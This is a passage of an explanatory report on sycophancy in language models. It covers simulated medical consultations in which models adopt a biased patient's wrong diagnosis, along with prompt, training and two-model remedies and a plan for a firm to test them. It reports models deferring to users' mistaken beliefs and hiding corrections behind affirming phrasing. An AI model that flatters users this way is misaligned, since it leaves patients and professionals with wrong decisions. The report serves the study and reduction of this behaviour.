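Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested instructions to the model in simulated consultations. They used 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and six model setups, one of them also GPT-4o-mini, played the doctor. The doctor never saw the exam text, so it had to learn about the case from the patient over three rounds of conversation before picking an option.

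In the standard version, the patient described everything evenly. In the biased version, the patient believed in whichever wrong option an earlier scoring step had rated most plausible. This patient stressed the symptoms that fitted that option, played down the rest and never changed their mind.

The researchers then repeated the biased consultations, testing three instructions to the model. The first told it to look for bias in what the patient said, the second to consider all relevant medical aspects, and the third to separate objective facts from subjective content before deciding. The last three columns show the change from the biased result in percentage points.

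| Model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |

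Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. It repeated the patient's mistake in about 61% of biased consultations, compared with about 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Only the instruction to consider everything, which doesn't mention bias, helped all six models. It recovered about half of the loss for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but only about an eighth for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Making the models' output less random didn't help.

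Sycophancy accounts for only part of the fall. The biased patient also gave a slanted history, which could mislead a doctor who had no wish to agree. Zuo and colleagues point out that between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's belief, compared with the third expected by chance. But the patient always believed the most tempting wrong option, which would probably attract more than a third of the errors anyway. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond quite differently.

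A model may correct a user without the user realizing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to people who stated something false while looking for information. Models often mixed their corrections with affirming phrases, hedges and roundabout wording. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, replies that pushed back could come across as neutral or even as agreement. An automated test would count such a reply as a success, even though the worker might still file $12,500.

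### Training the model to hold its ground

Training could in principle make these instructions unnecessary. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of models) from five model families, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tendency to abandon a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before that training but appeared in every checkpoint saved after it. So developers might be able to prevent at least this kind of sycophancy by changing that training.

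However, a rule that the model should keep its answer only when it is confident would need to rely on more than the model's existing confidence. When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

An older proposal changes the reward used in training. In CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman use a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to penalize signs of sycophancy. They intended the method for unwanted behavior that training on human ratings doesn't discourage enough.

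Any such method may also make the model stop accepting good corrections, as happened in the weight-removal experiment by Shapira and colleagues. A developer who tests only for sycophancy would miss this problem.

### Giving the diagnosis to a second model

Zuo and colleagues also tried dividing the work between two models. The original model interviewed the patient, then passed the whole conversation to o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which chose the diagnosis.

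| Interviewing model | Biased patient, one model | Biased patient, two-part system | Points lost to bias, one model | Points lost to bias, two-part system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |
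| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |

Five of the six models did much better when o1-mini made the diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two-part system recovered roughly 90% to 140% of the loss in the models that bias affected most. But they count every gain as recovery, even though o1-mini was also better at diagnosing standard patients. For Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, the system added 30.3 points with biased patients and 17.0 with standard ones, so only about 13 of the 30 points reflect extra protection against bias.

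o1-mini did best when it handled both the interview and the diagnosis. It got 85.1% of diagnoses right with biased patients, at least 9 points more than any two-part system, and bias lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points. The remaining reasons to split the work are therefore to reduce cost or to keep a more fluent model for the conversation, and the study measured neither cost nor fluency.

The split may have worked poorly because o1-mini received the whole conversation, including the patient's belief and replies in which the first model might already have agreed with it. o1-mini may also have asked better questions than the first model when it ran the interview itself. A stricter version would pass on only the symptoms, history and test results, but Zuo and colleagues didn't try one.

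Lopez and colleagues tested a different safeguard. They left the clinician's view in place, ran the model 20 times, and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Without this filter, models repeated an average of 32.1% of the clinician's potentially fatal suggestions at least once. The filter cut this to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps an expert had suggested, and the extra runs add to the cost.

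### What independence costs

Hiding the user's view can make a model's answer worse, because the model loses the benefit of expert input (20.4 points in the tests by Lopez and colleagues).

The loss to the final decision should be smaller, because some of that benefit probably came from copying and because experts still have their own diagnosis in mind when they read the model's answer. Lopez and colleagues couldn't tell how much came from copying. The real loss is information that only the user has. If the tax worker writes, "I moved to a state with no income tax, so I get $8,000," a good filter would remove the $8,000 and keep the move. Clinical notes are harder to filter because physicians choose which symptoms to record partly based on what they suspect.

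Lopez and colleagues suggest that users of models that easily defer to them should get the AI's answer before entering their own reasoning. This keeps the answer independent of the user's view, but it can anchor the user to it, as happened in the skin-condition study described earlier. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference between consulting the AI first and consulting it second.

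Software can avoid both problems by having the user record an answer in a separate field, sending the model only the case, and then showing the two answers together. The nephrology trial used much the same procedure, and its physicians did better with the AI than without it. But the procedure adds a step that busy people will be tempted to skip.

### An assistant that objects at random

Having the assistant challenge every user might seem safer. In the formal example, 600 of the 1,000 users are right and 400 are wrong on a question with two options. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin for each user and objects to half of the answers, and users switch after 70% of objections.

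This assistant objects to 300 right answers, and 210 of those users switch to the wrong one. It also objects to 200 wrong answers and corrects 140. Accuracy falls from 60% to 53%, below the 63.5% users reached with the assistant that gave way in 80% of disagreements. If it objected to everyone, accuracy would fall to 46%.

For objections that ignore the facts, the change in accuracy is:

*q* × *r* × (1 − 2*p*)

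where *q* is the share of answers the assistant objects to, *r* the share of objections after which users switch, and *p* the share of users who began right. Such objections help only when most users are wrong. This may be part of why the AI that contradicted every guess in the 2-4-6 puzzle did no visible harm, since few people there had the right rule to lose.

Objections do less damage if people respond by checking their work. Suppose the 500 users who hear one recheck their answers instead of switching automatically, and they fix 20% of the wrong answers and spoil 5% of the right ones. They fix 40 and spoil 15, so accuracy rises to 62.5%. The gain disappears if rechecking spoils more than about 13% of right answers. It is therefore safer for an assistant to say "please check which income each rate applies to" than to say "that's wrong" without having worked out the answer.

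### Which remedies have helped people

| Remedy | Models' answers | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the view out | More accurate for mistaken users in many tests | No known trial isolates this |
| Turn the view into a question | Less sycophantic | No known trial |
| Admit doubt | Correct diagnoses return to the list, though often not to the top | No known trial |
| Hide the view until the model has answered | Lists overlap less with the physician's | Physicians did better than without AI, but no trial compared this with showing the model their view |
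| Give the diagnosis to a second model | More accurate for five of six models | No known trial |
| Instruct the model to correct or judge on merit | Small, uneven gains in simulated consultations | No measurable gain in the email experiment |
| Train the model to resist | Can reduce sycophancy, sometimes along with openness to evidence | No known trial |

The strongest human evidence that correction helps is still the debugging experiment, though neither of its chatbots was much like an ordinary office assistant.

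### Testing a remedy on an organization's own decisions

A firm that prepares tax returns, for example, could test whether to hide its staff's figures from its assistant.

1. **Collect past cases with known answers.** The firm needs the figures that staff first wrote down, including the wrong ones. Invented mistakes may be easier or harder for the assistant to catch than real ones.

2. **Check whether the assistant has anything to add.** It answers each case several times without seeing a staff figure. If it is no more accurate than the staff, independence alone won't help much, and the firm should look for a better assistant or use it only on the cases where it does well.

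3. **Change one thing at a time.** The firm runs the same cases with the staff's figure, then with the figure and the remedy. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* uses this kind of matched comparison for an instruction against sycophancy. It also separates answers that go from right to wrong from those that go from right to uncertain, which is worth copying because an uncertain reply may still make someone check. The firm should include right figures and genuine new evidence too, to catch an assistant that has merely become stubborn.

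4. **Look for leaks.** If the remedy hides the figure, someone who hasn't seen it could try to guess it from the filtered message. Guesses that are better than the tax facts alone would allow mean that the filter isn't working.

5. **Run a trial with staff.** Everyone records an answer to a new case, then chance decides whether they get the ordinary assistant, the assistant with the remedy, or the same amount of time alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in corrected errors from 30% to 45%, the firm needs about 160 wrong first answers in each group. If staff begin wrong 40% of the time, that means about 400 cases per group, and more if each person handles many of them.

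6. **Score the decisions.** The earlier list of outcomes applies here, above all the shares of wrong starts corrected and right starts spoiled. Staff should also say what they think the assistant concluded, because they may have missed a polite correction. Satisfaction ratings can't replace any of this: in the experiments by Naveed and Fain, people's ratings of an assistant were a poor guide to the quality of what they wrote with it.

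7. **Weigh the errors and repeat the test.** A remedy that corrects 30 small overpayments and causes one serious underpayment may not be worth having. The firm should also rerun at least the model tests whenever the supplier changes the model, since a sentence that worked on one model may do nothing on the next.
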